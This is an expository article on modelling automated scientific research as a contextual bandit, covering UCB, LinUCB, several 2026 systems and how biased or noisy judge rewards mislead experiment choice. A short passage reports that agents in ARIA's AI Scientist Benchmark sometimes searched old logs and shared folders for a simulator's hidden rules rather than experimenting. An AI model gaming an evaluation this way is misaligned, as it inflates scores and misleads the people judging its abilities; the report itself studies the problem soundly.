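# Automated scientific discovery as a contextual bandit, and how scientific rewards are assigned

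## Contextual bandits and the research loop

In automated scientific discovery, a computer program does some or all of the work of proposing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and deciding what to try next. Most recent systems use a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on a large amount of text and can write prose and code. These systems work in a loop. In each round, the system reviews its results so far, picks an experiment, runs it and adds the output to its record.

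Each pass through the loop takes money or time, so it matters which experiment comes next. A standard model for such choices in statistics and computer science is the contextual bandit. A learner sees some information about its situation, picks one of several actions, and observes a numerical reward for that action only. It tries to maximize its total reward. Research fits this model fairly easily, except that an experiment usually produces a plot, a log file or a page of text instead of a reward, so somebody has to decide how much that output was worth.

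### Actions, rewards and regret

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name "multi-armed bandit" to a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. In the simplest version, a learner has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In round t, the learner picks an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, usually between 0 and 1. Each action a has a fixed average reward μ(a) that the learner does not know.

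Bandit feedback shows only the result of the action that was chosen. For example, a news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicks on it, but not whether the same reader would have clicked on another. An investor who buys one stock gets more information, because the day's prices also show how the other stocks would have done. Research mostly gives bandit feedback, because a group sees results only from the experiments it runs. If it uses its week of computing time on a larger model, it does not find out what a cleaner dataset would have done.

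So the learner faces a trade-off. If it keeps repeating the action that looks best (exploitation), it may never discover that another one is better. If it keeps trying the others (exploration), it spends rounds on actions that may well be worse. Regret measures how well a learner handles this. It is the reward lost, over all rounds, by not having picked the best action each time:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(a) − μ(aₜ) ]

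Suppose a laboratory has tried three research directions 10, 5 and 1 times, and their true average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Compared with the best direction, each try of the second loses 0.1 in expected reward and the single try of the third loses 0.3, so the regret is 5 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The laboratory could not calculate this itself because it does not know the true averages, so regret is a measure for outside observers comparing decision rules.

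Bandit feedback also limits what a laboratory can learn from old records. The logs contain rewards only for the experiments that were run, so they don't show how a different way of choosing experiments would have done in the rounds where it would have chosen differently. Slivkins describes the usual remedy, inverse propensity scoring, which keeps only the rounds where both methods agree, divides each reward by the probability with which the original method made that choice, and divides the sum by the total number of rounds. This works if the original choices were partly random and the log includes the probabilities, so it can't be used for a laboratory that always ran whichever experiment looked best.

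### The upper confidence bound

An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule handles the trade-off by treating each action as if it were as good as the data so far allow. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest sum. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) introduced a version called UCB1 in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Its bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of tries so far across all actions, n is the number of tries of the action in question, and ln is the natural logarithm.

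Suppose the laboratory's observed averages happen to equal the true ones. After 16 experiments, t = 16 and 2 ln t is about 5.55:

| Direction | Tries (n) | Average reward | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.6 | 0.745 | 1.345 |
| Second | 5 | 0.5 | 1.053 | 1.553 |
| Third | 1 | 0.3 | 2.355 | 2.655 |

UCB1 picks the third direction, which has the worst record, because one try leaves its average very uncertain. If that direction keeps returning 0.3, its bonus falls quickly, and UCB1 picks it for three rounds in a row before switching to the second direction. Slivkins points out that an action can rank first either because its average is high, in which case it is probably a good choice, or because it has had few tries, in which case the learner gains information by trying it.

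The table also shows that the rule is blunt on a small budget. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so an upper bound of 2.655 carries no information about the third direction. After 16 experiments, UCB1 amounts to trying whichever direction has been tried least. Its guarantee is for the long run. Auer and colleagues proved that its expected regret after T rounds is at most 8 ln T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions, plus a constant, where Δ is the gap between an action's average and the best one. Logarithmic growth is very slow, and Lai and Robbins had already shown that no rule can improve on it in the long run. But for gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 the bound is roughly 107 ln T, which drops below the regret of choosing the worst direction every time only after about 2,800 experiments. UCB1 may do far better than its bound.

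Auer and colleagues also tried a variant with a smaller bonus that depends on how much an action's rewards vary. In the example, the bonuses are 0.26, 0.37 and 0.83, so the third direction still has the highest score, but by a smaller margin. The variant did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all of their experiments, though they could not prove a regret bound for it.

### Adding the context

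A plain bandit looks for one best action, but in research there rarely is one. Consider a system that trains neural networks and watches the training loss, a measure of error that should fall during training. If the loss is still falling when a run ends, it often makes sense to train for longer. If the loss has diverged (shot upwards), it makes more sense to restart with a lower learning rate, which sets the size of the steps by which training adjusts the network. Knowing which action is better on average is of little use here, because the right choice depends on how the loss behaved in the last run.

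In a contextual bandit the learner therefore sees a context xₜ before it chooses, and the average reward μ(a | x) depends on both action and context. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every context. The yardstick changes accordingly, since the best action may now differ from round to round:

R(T) = Σₜ [ maxₐ μ(a | xₜ) − μ(aₜ | xₜ) ]

One could run a separate copy of UCB1 for each context. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) describes this approach and its drawback, which is that nothing learned in one context carries over to another, so regret grows with the number of contexts multiplied by the number of actions. This would not work for a research record, because no two sets of plots and logs are the same and nearly every context would be new.

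The usual way out is to describe the context by a list of numbers, or features, and to assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with a separate set of weights θₐ for each action. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built the best-known algorithm of this type, LinUCB, to choose stories for the front page of Yahoo. It picks the action with the highest value of

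xᵀθ̂ₐ + α √( xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x )

The first term is the predicted reward, using weights θ̂ₐ estimated from past rounds. The second is the uncertainty bonus. The matrix Aₐ adds up the contexts in which the algorithm has already tried action a, so the bonus is large when the present context is unlike those. The constant α sets how much the algorithm explores.

As a small example of the formula, suppose the context has two yes-or-no features, "loss still falling" and "loss diverged", exactly one of which holds, and α is 0.5. The estimate then simplifies to the total reward divided by (number of tries + 1), and the bonus to α divided by the square root of (number of tries + 1). The added 1 pulls the estimate towards zero when there have been few tries. The rewards in this example are invented.

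| Latest run | Next experiment | Tries | Total reward | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss still falling | Train longer | 4 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Loss still falling | Restart, lower rate | 3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Loss diverged | Train longer | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Loss diverged | Restart, lower rate | 3 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The same history leads to longer training in one context and to a restart in the other. With two such features, the method still amounts to keeping separate counts. It becomes more useful with graded features, such as the slope of the loss curve or the remaining budget, because the learner can then use the weights to predict the reward at a slope it has never seen. On a record of more than 33 million events from the Yahoo page, Li and colleagues got 12.5% more clicks with LinUCB than with a standard bandit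 that ignored the context. They also offer a second interpretation of the bonus that suits science rather well, in which it rises and falls with how much one more observation would reduce uncertainty about the weights.

Logs and notes are text, so they need one more step. A common approach is to turn them into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. Alternatively, an LLM can read the text and estimate the rewards itself. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on made-up film recommendations and on sorting questions and customer complaints by topic. It found that, overall, ordinary numerical bandits on embeddings match or beat the LLM-based ones at a fraction of the cost. In one of the exceptions, where an LLM also set the rewards, an LLM-based predictor ended with lower regret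 than LinUCB (35.6 against 43.2), although the spreads of the two results overlap.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws, whereas UCB uses a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights, draws one set of weights from it, and takes the action that would be best if those weights were true. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) describes this procedure for the linear case. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes looks best by chance under the drawn weights, so the learner tries it. As data accumulate, the draws vary less and this happens less often.

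### One round of research

Suppose a system is trying to improve a small language model and has 20 hours of computing time left. Its record holds the loss curve of the latest run, which flattened after 4,000 steps, a log with some memory warnings, and notes on six earlier runs. The context is this record and the remaining budget. The available actions are to double the training data, widen the network or raise the learning rate. The system doubles the data, and some hours later it has a new loss curve, log and table of errors.

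That output is an observation, and a person or program still has to assign it a reward. Suppose the final loss fell from 2.31 to 2.28, the run took twice as long, and the curve has an odd spike near step 2,000. Whether this deserves a reward of 0.1 or 0.9 depends on whether 0.03 is more than the usual difference between two identical runs, whether the spike points to a bug, and what the experiment was for. The result is a small success if the goal was a better model, but it may be very useful or useless if the goal was to learn why the earlier curve went flat.

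The gap is easiest to see where the experiment does return a number. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) treats discovery as experimentation on a fixed budget. In one example, a simulated world with an altered law of gravitation, the system chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force between them. The final score depends on the error of the law the system proposes after the budget runs out, so a force of 3 newtons is no better than a force of 2. The score is not divided among the individual measurements.

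Bandit theory covers part of this. Slivkins mentions partial monitoring, a family of models in which each action brings a reward and a separate message of any kind, and the learner may see only the message. But in those models the reward exists and has a definite link to the action even when the learner doesn't see it, whereas in research people first have to decide what the reward is.

Ideally, the reward would measure scientific value, which is how much a result adds to reliable and useful knowledge. Nobody can compute that when an experiment ends, so systems use a proxy reward, a stand-in score that a program or a person can produce right away. One proxy is the fall in the loss. Another is a verdict from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or rank ideas, results or papers. The judge may return one overall score, or several that follow a rubric, a written list of criteria.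 Judges can also assess images. In *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (2025), a model that takes in both images and text checks each plot against a rubric for the field and sends faulty plots back for correction.

A judge's scores contain errors. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models*, a survey by Bouneffouf and Feraud (2025), calls LLM-generated evaluations "often noisy and unreliable" and describes one response, asking the model which of two candidates is better instead of asking for absolute scores. A judge is calibrated if its stated scores or probabilities agree with what people later find. For example, about 70% of the ideas it gives a 70% chance of working should work. A UCB rule also needs an estimate of how uncertain each score is, and Berdica and colleagues note that LLMs are poor at providing one. They ask the model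 the same question several times and use the spread of its answers as the bonus. This detects inconsistent answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would still look certain.

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the proxy reward without raising the scientific value it stands for. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests whether AI agents can work out the hidden rules of a simulator by experiment. In early runs, some agents could see old logs and shared folders, and they sometimes searched previous attempts for the rules when they were supposed to run new experiments. ARIA remarks that this is not irrational, since old logs are useful evidence. But a high score obtained that way would be weak evidence that an agent can discover anything, and the organisers closed off the access. A faulty reward can also do harm without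 any gaming, by steering later choices.

### Two neighbouring models

Scientists who automate experiments often use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. It resembles a bandit and shares some of its mathematics. A surrogate model, commonly a Gaussian process, predicts the result of every possible experiment and how uncertain each prediction is. An acquisition function, such as UCB, uses both to select the next experiment. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, give the example of designing an antibody, a protein that binds to a chosen target. The input is a sequence of amino acids, and a laboratory test or a simulator returns a noisy estimate of how tightly the protein binds. This result updates the surrogate model, and the loop repeats.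 Yu and colleagues estimate that a single experiment in a typical materials problem takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, so people choose each one carefully.

In the antibody case, the objective is numerical and set before the first experiment, and in standard Bayesian optimisation the function being optimised stays the same from round to round. The goal is to find the best sequence, so poor results along the way matter only because of the resources they use. In a contextual bandit, the learner tries to maximise the total reward over all rounds, and the best action can change with a context that the learner does not choose. The two overlap, since some forms of Bayesian optimisation include context, and in some bandit problems only the final recommendation counts.

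The other closely related model is the Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. The learner is in a state, and its action affects both the immediate reward and the probabilities of the states that come next. A good choice therefore maximises the immediate reward plus the expected value of later rewards. For example, writing a program that loads a new dataset yields no finding, but it may make the next ten experiments possible. Writing it can be the best choice from the start in a Markov decision process, but a contextual bandit counts only the immediate reward, so the program earns nothing unless whoever assigns the reward gives credit for it in advance.

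Research looks more like the second model, since every experiment changes the record from which the next choice starts. People use the bandit anyway because it does not require them to model how one state leads to the next, which would be very hard for a research project. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one in *OLIVIA*, which puts LinUCB on top of an unchanged LLM to choose which software tool to call next. They acknowledge that each call alters the history on which later calls depend, and they rely on similar situations coming up again across many tasks. OLIVIA improved on the unadapted LLM on all four of their benchmarks. However, its reward was 1 if the chosen tool was on a list of correct tools and 0 if not, and a research project has no such list.

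### Comet-H

Young and Bjørner (2026), in *Theory Under Construction*, apply the bandit description to a working research system. Their system, Comet-H, steers language models as they build research software, where theory, code, benchmarks and paper have to develop together. At each step, its controller chooses one of 17 kinds of prompt, such as "tighten the benchmarks", "audit the claims" or "rewrite the paper". These prompts are the bandit's arms. The context is what the project's files lack, which the controller reassesses by rereading them at each step, along with any unfinished follow-up work. The controller gives each prompt p a linear score, wₚ · x + bₚ, where x is the context, and chooses the highest-scoring prompt among those allowed at that point. For example, if the benchmarks are the weakest part of the project, it chooses the benchmark prompt.

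So far this is LinUCB without the bonus. Young and Bjørner left out random exploration because, they argue, restrictions on which prompts are available at a given moment and the growing weight of neglected checks already provide variety. They also recognise that the prompts change the project the controller scores, so an arm's value drifts during a run. To address this, they reduce the weight of old obligations over time. An unfinished task loses half its weight every eight steps, which means multiplying the weight by 2^(−1/8), or about 0.92, at each step.

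The larger departure from a contextual bandit is that Comet-H never learns. Its designers set the weights by hand and kept them fixed so that anyone can see why the controller chose a given prompt. The controller scores how badly the project needs a kind of work before that work happens. It gets no measure afterwards of how valuable the work was, and it has no way to learn from one. Comet-H has contexts, arms and a policy, but it uses its designers' fixed judgement in place of a reward.

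The results do not show clearly how good that judgement is. The system has produced 46 software repositories. The most thoroughly tested, a Python bug finder called a3, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed bugs and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.768 on 90 test cases, against 0.364 for the next-best tool. Although a3 performed well, this does not show that the hand-set weights chose better prompts than a fixed order or a learned policy would have. The controller's regret is also undefined, because there is no reward for each prompt.

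## What the bandit formulation assumes about research

Comet-H chooses between kinds of work without ever receiving a reward. In *Explore-Then-Commit with Intelligent Dynamic Expertise Amplification*, Balija and Sahoo (2026) instead define a numerical reward for research and look for the strategy that collects the most of it. Their framework, IDEA, treats a research career or a funding cycle as a contextual bandit in which people get better at whatever they work on. Its reward and proofs are explicit, so IDEA is a good place to check what the bandit formulation assumes.

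### IDEA's arms and reward

The arms are K research directions, such as federated learning or quantum machine learning. In each of T rounds the researcher works on one direction and receives a reward between 0 and 1:

R = 0.7 × incremental progress + 0.25 × breakthrough + 0.05 × serendipity

Incremental progress follows a learning curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Breakthroughs are rare events whose rate depends on the direction, and lucky finds have a small chance of occurring at any step. IDEA uses an explore-then-commit strategy, which samples the directions for a set number of rounds and then stays with one. After that, expertise, which raises rewards, builds up according to Eₜ₊₁ = AEₜ + Buₜ + noise, where A sets how much the researcher retains and Buₜ is what training adds.

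Balija and Sahoo chose the weights by intuition, reasoning that most progress is incremental. When they raised or lowered each weight by 0.1, the best share of time to spend exploring stayed between 10% and 15%. Their advice therefore depends little on the exact weights, but this is not evidence that the weighted sum measures scientific value. The research careers are also simulated, so the program that generates a career determines when a breakthrough has happened, whereas researchers in a real laboratory might need years to recognize one.

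Balija and Sahoo ran 100 simulated researchers per strategy for 100 steps each. Some of the results:

| Strategy | Mean total reward |
|---|---|
| Explore for 10% of the time, then commit | 15.47 |
| Explore for 40% of the time, then commit | 15.09 |
| Thompson sampling | 13.93 |
| Best so far, with occasional random choices | 13.39 |
| UCB | 12.54 |

The paper reports a 15.5% lead over all state-of-the-art bandit methods, but that is the lead over the method in the fourth row. The lead over Thompson sampling is 11.1%. Commitment clearly outperforms the standard rules in this simulation, but how long to explore is much less clear because the first two rows differ by only about one standard error.

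The real datasets concern students. In the larger one, from an online mathematics tutor, the ten arms are difficulty levels, and the reward is 1 if the chosen level matches the student's true level and 0 otherwise. In the other, the arms are bands of final grades. IDEA's mean reward on the tutoring data was 21.7% higher than that of the best competing method, but the task there was to guess a student's level, and neither dataset involves research.

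### Problems in the argument

IDEA's guarantee rests on exploring for long enough to find the best direction. Balija and Sahoo bound the probability of committing to a wrong one, after τ rounds of exploration, by

K · exp( −τΔ² / (2Kσ²) )

where Δ is the gap between the best direction and the next best, and σ² measures the noise in the rewards. They want this probability to be at most K/T, so that a wrong commitment costs little on average even over T rounds. Solving for τ gives 2Kσ² log T / Δ². The exploration length they state is the square root of that.

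In the UCB example, the laboratory has three directions, and the gap between the best two is 0.1. If σ² is 1/4, the largest value possible for rewards between 0 and 1, and T is 10,000, the laboratory needs 1,382 rounds of exploration, but the stated formula gives 38. After 38 rounds, the bound on the error probability is 2.3, which guarantees nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Using the correct exploration length would repair this part of the proof, since regret would still grow much more slowly than T. But the laboratory would have to know Δ before it started, and Δ depends on the averages it is exploring to estimate. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, analyse the case of two actions with normally distributed rewards, and call a fixed exploration length "hopeless" when Δ is unknown. A learner can instead explore until the data separate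 the two actions. Even then, its regret in the long run is about 4 log T / Δ, twice that of a good UCB rule, because it has to keep its choice even if later results are disappointing.

That seems to contradict IDEA's simulations, where commitment easily beats UCB. But Garivier and colleagues assume that rewards stay the same over time, whereas IDEA's researchers get higher rewards by staying with one option. The simulations are also short, and UCB explores heavily in its first 100 rounds. Commitment may well be good advice for a researcher who improves with practice, but the proof doesn't establish this.

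Balija and Sahoo also derive a negative regret for IDEA over long periods, and they present this as a guarantee that competing methods lack. The regret is negative because they compare IDEA with a policy that never gains expertise. Expected regret against the best possible policy can't be negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best direction yields a reward of 0.5 a round for a beginner and 0.8 for an expert, and that expertise comes immediately to anyone who commits to the direction. A researcher who explores for 10 rounds at 0.4 and then commits for 90 rounds at 0.8 gets 76. A permanent beginner in the best direction gets 50, so the regret is −26. Someone who worked in that direction from the start and gained expertise would get 80, so the regret against that policy is +4.

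A separate problem is that the algorithm listing gives IDEA information a bandit learner would not have. In each exploration round, IDEA plays an action aₜ and observes a reward of 0 or 1, but it then stores the context with the correct action, aₜ*. On the tutoring data, a reward of 0 rules out one difficulty level and leaves nine. A learner that chose levels at random would find the correct one in about 150 of the 1,500 exploration rounds. Under the listing, IDEA is given the correct level in all 1,500 and fits an ordinary classifier to those answers. If the experiments followed the listing, this extra information may explain the 21.7% lead.

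### New options, late results and changing returns

These faults are specific to one paper, and a more careful proof could avoid them. The assumptions behind the bandit model are harder to avoid.

A bandit chooses from a fixed list of actions, whereas a research group must first think of its experiments, which is a large part of the work. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, for example, proposing or revising a hypothesis is one of the actions the system can take. In *PrimeScientist*, by Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), the system starts with no plans. At each step it can draft new plans, carry one out or stop, and drafting and testing draw on the same budget.

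UCB1 gives an untried action an infinite bonus, so it tests every action once before repeating any. A language model can write plans faster than anyone can test them, so UCB1 would keep testing new plans and never return to a good one. PrimeScientist instead gives each untested plan a provisional value, based on the results of the plan it was developed from and the language model's estimate of how promising it is.

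The standard bandit formulation also assumes that each reward arrives before the next choice. In drug screening, modern equipment often tests 96 or more compounds at a time, so the chemist must choose them all before seeing any results. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) constructs problems in which the best one-at-a-time strategy finds more targets than the best strategy with batches of size b, by a factor that grows at least as fast as b / log T. These are extreme cases, but a laboratory is in a similar position whenever results take months and it has to start other work in the meantime. A proxy reward can shorten the wait. For example, a new model's test accuracy may be available the same day, while it may take a year to learn whether the finding holds up on other data.

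The basic model assumes that rewards stay stable. In research, they rise as researchers master a method and fall as the easy problems run out. Discounted UCB and similar rules handle changes that come from outside, such as a competitor publishing first, by giving old results less weight, but discounting does not estimate how good a laboratory would become at a method it has barely tried.

Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, study this situation, in which each try of an action can raise its average reward. They measure regret against a policy that also improves with practice, which is the comparison IDEA needed. They show that two problems can look identical for a number of tries proportional to T before an action's reward rises in one and stays flat in the other. A learner may therefore abandon an action before it improves or keep trying one that never will. Even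 if gains shrink with every try, as they do on most learning curves, any rule will have a regret of at least about T/64 on some problem, which is small over 100 rounds but grows in proportion to T. Fiandri and colleagues get slower growth with a UCB-type rule when the learning curves flatten quickly enough.

### An experiment that fails and still pays

The assumption that actions don't change later contexts is reasonable for a news site, where showing one reader a headline has little effect on who visits next. It fails in research, as the data-loading program showed, and a failed experiment can be valuable because it changes later contexts.

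Suppose a laboratory is looking for compounds that block an enzyme and can run 11 more tests. Each test currently has a 30% chance of finding one. The laboratory suspects that its buffer solution is faulty, and it could use one test on a control, a compound that already works elsewhere. Testing the control cannot find a new compound, so its immediate reward is 0. But if the control fails, the laboratory will replace the buffer, and the chance of success in each of the other 10 tests will rise to 50%.

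The failed control then adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 expected finds, but the laboratory gives up the 0.3 expected finds from the ordinary test it replaced. Beforehand, the laboratory has to multiply the gain by the probability p that the buffer is faulty, so the control is worth running if 2p is more than 0.3, or p is above 15%. If only one test were left after the control, the gain would be at most 0.2, and the control would never be worth running. A contextual bandit whose reward is the number of compounds found compares 0.3 expected finds from the ordinary test with 0 from the control, so it never runs the control, however likely the fault is.

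Jiang and colleagues give a general formula for this in what they call active search, the task of finding as many members of a rare class as possible on a fixed budget. The value of a test is the probability that it succeeds plus the expected number of later successes, given what the test reveals. A policy that looks only one or two steps ahead can do arbitrarily worse than one that looks further. Calculating the value exactly is impossible in practice because there are too many possible futures. Their approximation assumes that after the next test, the laboratory will choose all its remaining tests at once. The future value is then the sum of the highest remaining probabilities, as in the buffer example. According to *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024), this method explores while the budget is large, turns to the likeliest candidates as the budget runs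 down, and finds more members of the class than a policy that looks only one step ahead.

Evidence from research agents also suggests that early actions shape later ones. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming problem, from the same starting point. The best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. Most runs kept refining solutions similar to their early ones. Cai and colleagues then split a run into four branches at fixed points, keeping the files but clearing the conversation, and continued from the best branch. On 13 tasks with equal budgets, the average normalised score with this method was 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs.

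They also tested the parts separately on 11 of the tasks. Clearing the conversation without splitting the run raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55. The agent had written much of that conversation itself, so its own record was apparently making its results worse. A contextual bandit cannot easily represent this, because its context is information the learner receives and would have no reason to throw away.

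### The best result or the highest average

Over a fixed number of rounds, maximising the total reward is the same as maximising the average. But someone looking for a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound needs only one good answer, however many other attempts fail.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define a discovery as finding a solution s whose reward R(s) exceeds r_sota, the reward of the best known solution. The larger the difference, the more significant the discovery. They model the problem as a Markov decision process in which a state is a candidate solution, an action is the reasoning and code that a language model writes, and the next state is the resulting candidate. They point out that a policy may have a very low average reward as long as it beats the record once.

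The two goals can favour different experiments. Suppose one research direction always returns 0.6, while another returns 0.9 one time in ten and 0.1 otherwise. The second averages 0.18, so each try adds 0.42 to the regret. Over 20 experiments, however, it has an 88% chance of reaching 0.9 at least once. If the current record is 0.7, only the second direction can lead to a discovery.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep training their language model on the one problem they want to solve, and they train it to maximise log E[exp(βR)] instead of the average reward E[R]. This gives more weight to high rewards as β increases. Dividing the result by β puts it back on the scale of the rewards. In the example, the steady direction is then worth 0.6 at any β, while the risky one is worth 0.22 when β is 1 and 0.67 when β is 10. To decide which earlier solution to build on, they use a variant of UCB that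 scores each solution by the best result it has led to so far, whereas most such rules use the average.

The method set records on several problems. One was a program for graphics processors that runs in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Speed is easy to measure, and there was a clear record to beat. An experiment showing why an older program was slow would not count as a discovery under this definition.

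Yu, Bai and colleagues also judge a run by its best result, and they explore less as the budget runs out. PrimeScientist picks a branch of its tree of plans with probability proportional to the branch's average reward raised to the power 1/r (at most 10), where r is the fraction of the budget left. If two branches average 0.6 and 0.3, the odds are 2 to 1 at the start, 4 to 1 at half the budget and about 1,000 to 1 when a tenth is left. On eight tasks the best rewards averaged 0.598, compared with 0.551 for UCT, which applies a UCB rule to the tree, and 0.546 for random choice. The standard UCB bonus did hardly better than random choice here, but these figures come from a single search per task, so the ranking could easily change.

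A third goal, between these two, is to minimize *simple regret*, which *Causal Contextual Bandits with Adaptive Context* (2024) defines as the gap between the average reward of the best action and that of the action the learner finally recommends. This goal would suit a company that has to choose one drug to take into trials. Poor results along the way don't matter, but one lucky result is not enough, because the drug has to work reliably.

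### When a bandit is good enough

A bandit formulation can work even when its assumptions don't all hold exactly. If every available experiment would improve later choices by about the same amount, that benefit cancels out when comparing them, and the immediate reward is enough to choose between them. This is roughly true when a laboratory screens hundreds of similar compounds with the same test. It is also true of the last experiment in a budget, because there are no later choices to improve.

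The campaigns in *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, come fairly close to the standard conditions. Each fixes the objective, the range of possible designs and the budget in advance, and the agent decides which designs to measure. But even here, an agent has to find good designs and deliver a model that predicts results well to pass, rather than being scored by its total reward. Measuring a poor design can therefore be useful if it improves the model.

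The other way to keep the bandit is to include future value in the reward. If the buffer control earns a reward of 2p for the finds it makes possible, a bandit will choose it whenever it should. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, describes a score of this kind, which credits an action with improvements in prediction, causal understanding, explanation and novelty, and subtracts its cost and risk. Choosing an experiment then becomes simple, but the difficulty moves to estimating those improvements. I think this is the main drawback of the bandit formulation for open-ended research.

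### Earlier models of scientific choice

Philosophers of science used bandit models well before language models existed, mostly to study scientific communities. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who choose between competing theories and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, although it took longer to agree. If everyone hears about a few unlucky early results, everyone may drop the better theory, and then nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. Later simulations found this benefit only under some conditions, mainly when the better theory is hard to tell from the worse one, so the finding is weak support for telling real scientists to communicate less.

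*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes the Robot Scientist, a system that chose its next experiment as it worked out what certain yeast genes do. It grew yeast strains that each lacked a gene, added various nutrients and observed which strains recovered. Biologists already knew the answers, so King and colleagues could check the robot's conclusions. The nutrients varied in price, and the choice of experiment took cost into account. According to teaching slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, while more than one hypothesis remains, the program works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, then runs the experiment with the lowest expected cost of experimentation.

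The rule can choose an expensive test over the cheapest one, because a test that eliminates half of the hypotheses can make several cheap ones unnecessary later. It therefore rewards information that a bandit rewarded for each finding would ignore. The strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, and it was competitive with human performance. The robot, later named Adam, went on to make new discoveries about yeast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls it the first machine to do so through its own cycle of hypotheses and physical experiments.

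Adam derived its hypotheses and predictions from a logical model of yeast metabolism. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) also chooses experiments that separate hypotheses, but a language model proposes the hypotheses and revises them as data come in. It recovered more of the hidden mechanisms in three sets of simulated problems than earlier methods did, with fewer experiments. Its results depend on the quality of the proposals, since an experiment that separates two wrong hypotheses may do little to reveal the right one.

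## How errors in an assigned reward change the choice of experiment

When a person or a language model assigns a reward to an experiment, that reward is only an estimate of the experiment's scientific value. Some errors in it have no effect on which experiment comes next, while others can keep a laboratory on the wrong direction for as long as it works. A simple model separates them by writing the reward for an action a as

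r = v(a) + b(a) + ε

where v(a) is the scientific value of the action, b(a) is bias and ε is noise. Bias is the part of the judge's error that comes back every time the judge scores the same action. Noise changes from one scoring to the next and averages out to zero. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a similar model to trace errors through hiring panels, peer review and groups of LLM judges.

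### Bias

If a judge overrates every action by 0.2, the best action still has the highest average reward, so the choice stays the same. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the judge can also overrate actions more in some contexts than in others without changing the choice, as long as it overrates all the actions within a context equally. An equal bias does matter if a laboratory runs every idea that scores above a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a judge that overrates everything by 0.2 will let through ideas worth just over 0.5.

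A bias that differs between actions can reverse their ranking. Suppose direction A is worth 0.60 and direction B is worth 0.50, and the judge is right about A on average but overrates B by 0.15. B's average reward is then 0.65, so a learner that goes by average reward chooses B every round and loses 0.10 each time, or 100 units of value in 1,000 rounds. Its regret calculated from the judge's scores is zero, so the loss would not appear in its records. If the judge overrated B by only 0.05, A would still have the higher average reward, but the gap would shrink from 0.10 to 0.05, and UCB1 would need about four times as many tries to detect it.

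The confidence bonus does not correct the bias, because it accounts only for noise. UCB1 still tries A from time to time, so it loses less at first. If the observed averages are exactly 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B, it picks B in about 64% of the first 1,000 rounds and about 95% of the first 100,000. Its choices get worse with more data because the bonuses shrink and the biased averages have more influence.

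In *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a learner can consult a cheap, biased source, such as an LLM judge, or a more expensive, accurate one. For the cheap source, the method widens the usual confidence interval by a bound on how far the source's average may lie from the truth. If that bound is 0.15, even unlimited scoring by the cheap source places A only between 0.45 and 0.75 and B between 0.50 and 0.80. These intervals overlap, so the learner needs accurate measurements to tell which is better. The method assumes that the bound is known, and a laboratory would have to estimate it from cases where it already knows the answer.

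How much bias a learner can tolerate depends on the gap in reward between its options. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) analyses linear bandits whose feedback is the true value plus noise and a bias of at most ε. Its regret bound includes a term that grows with ε × T, where T is the number of rounds. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) studies a related error, in which a weighted sum of features does not quite fit the rewards. When there are more actions than rounds, as there often are in research, regret stays constant if this error is small compared with the gap, but regret can grow in proportion to T if the error is larger.

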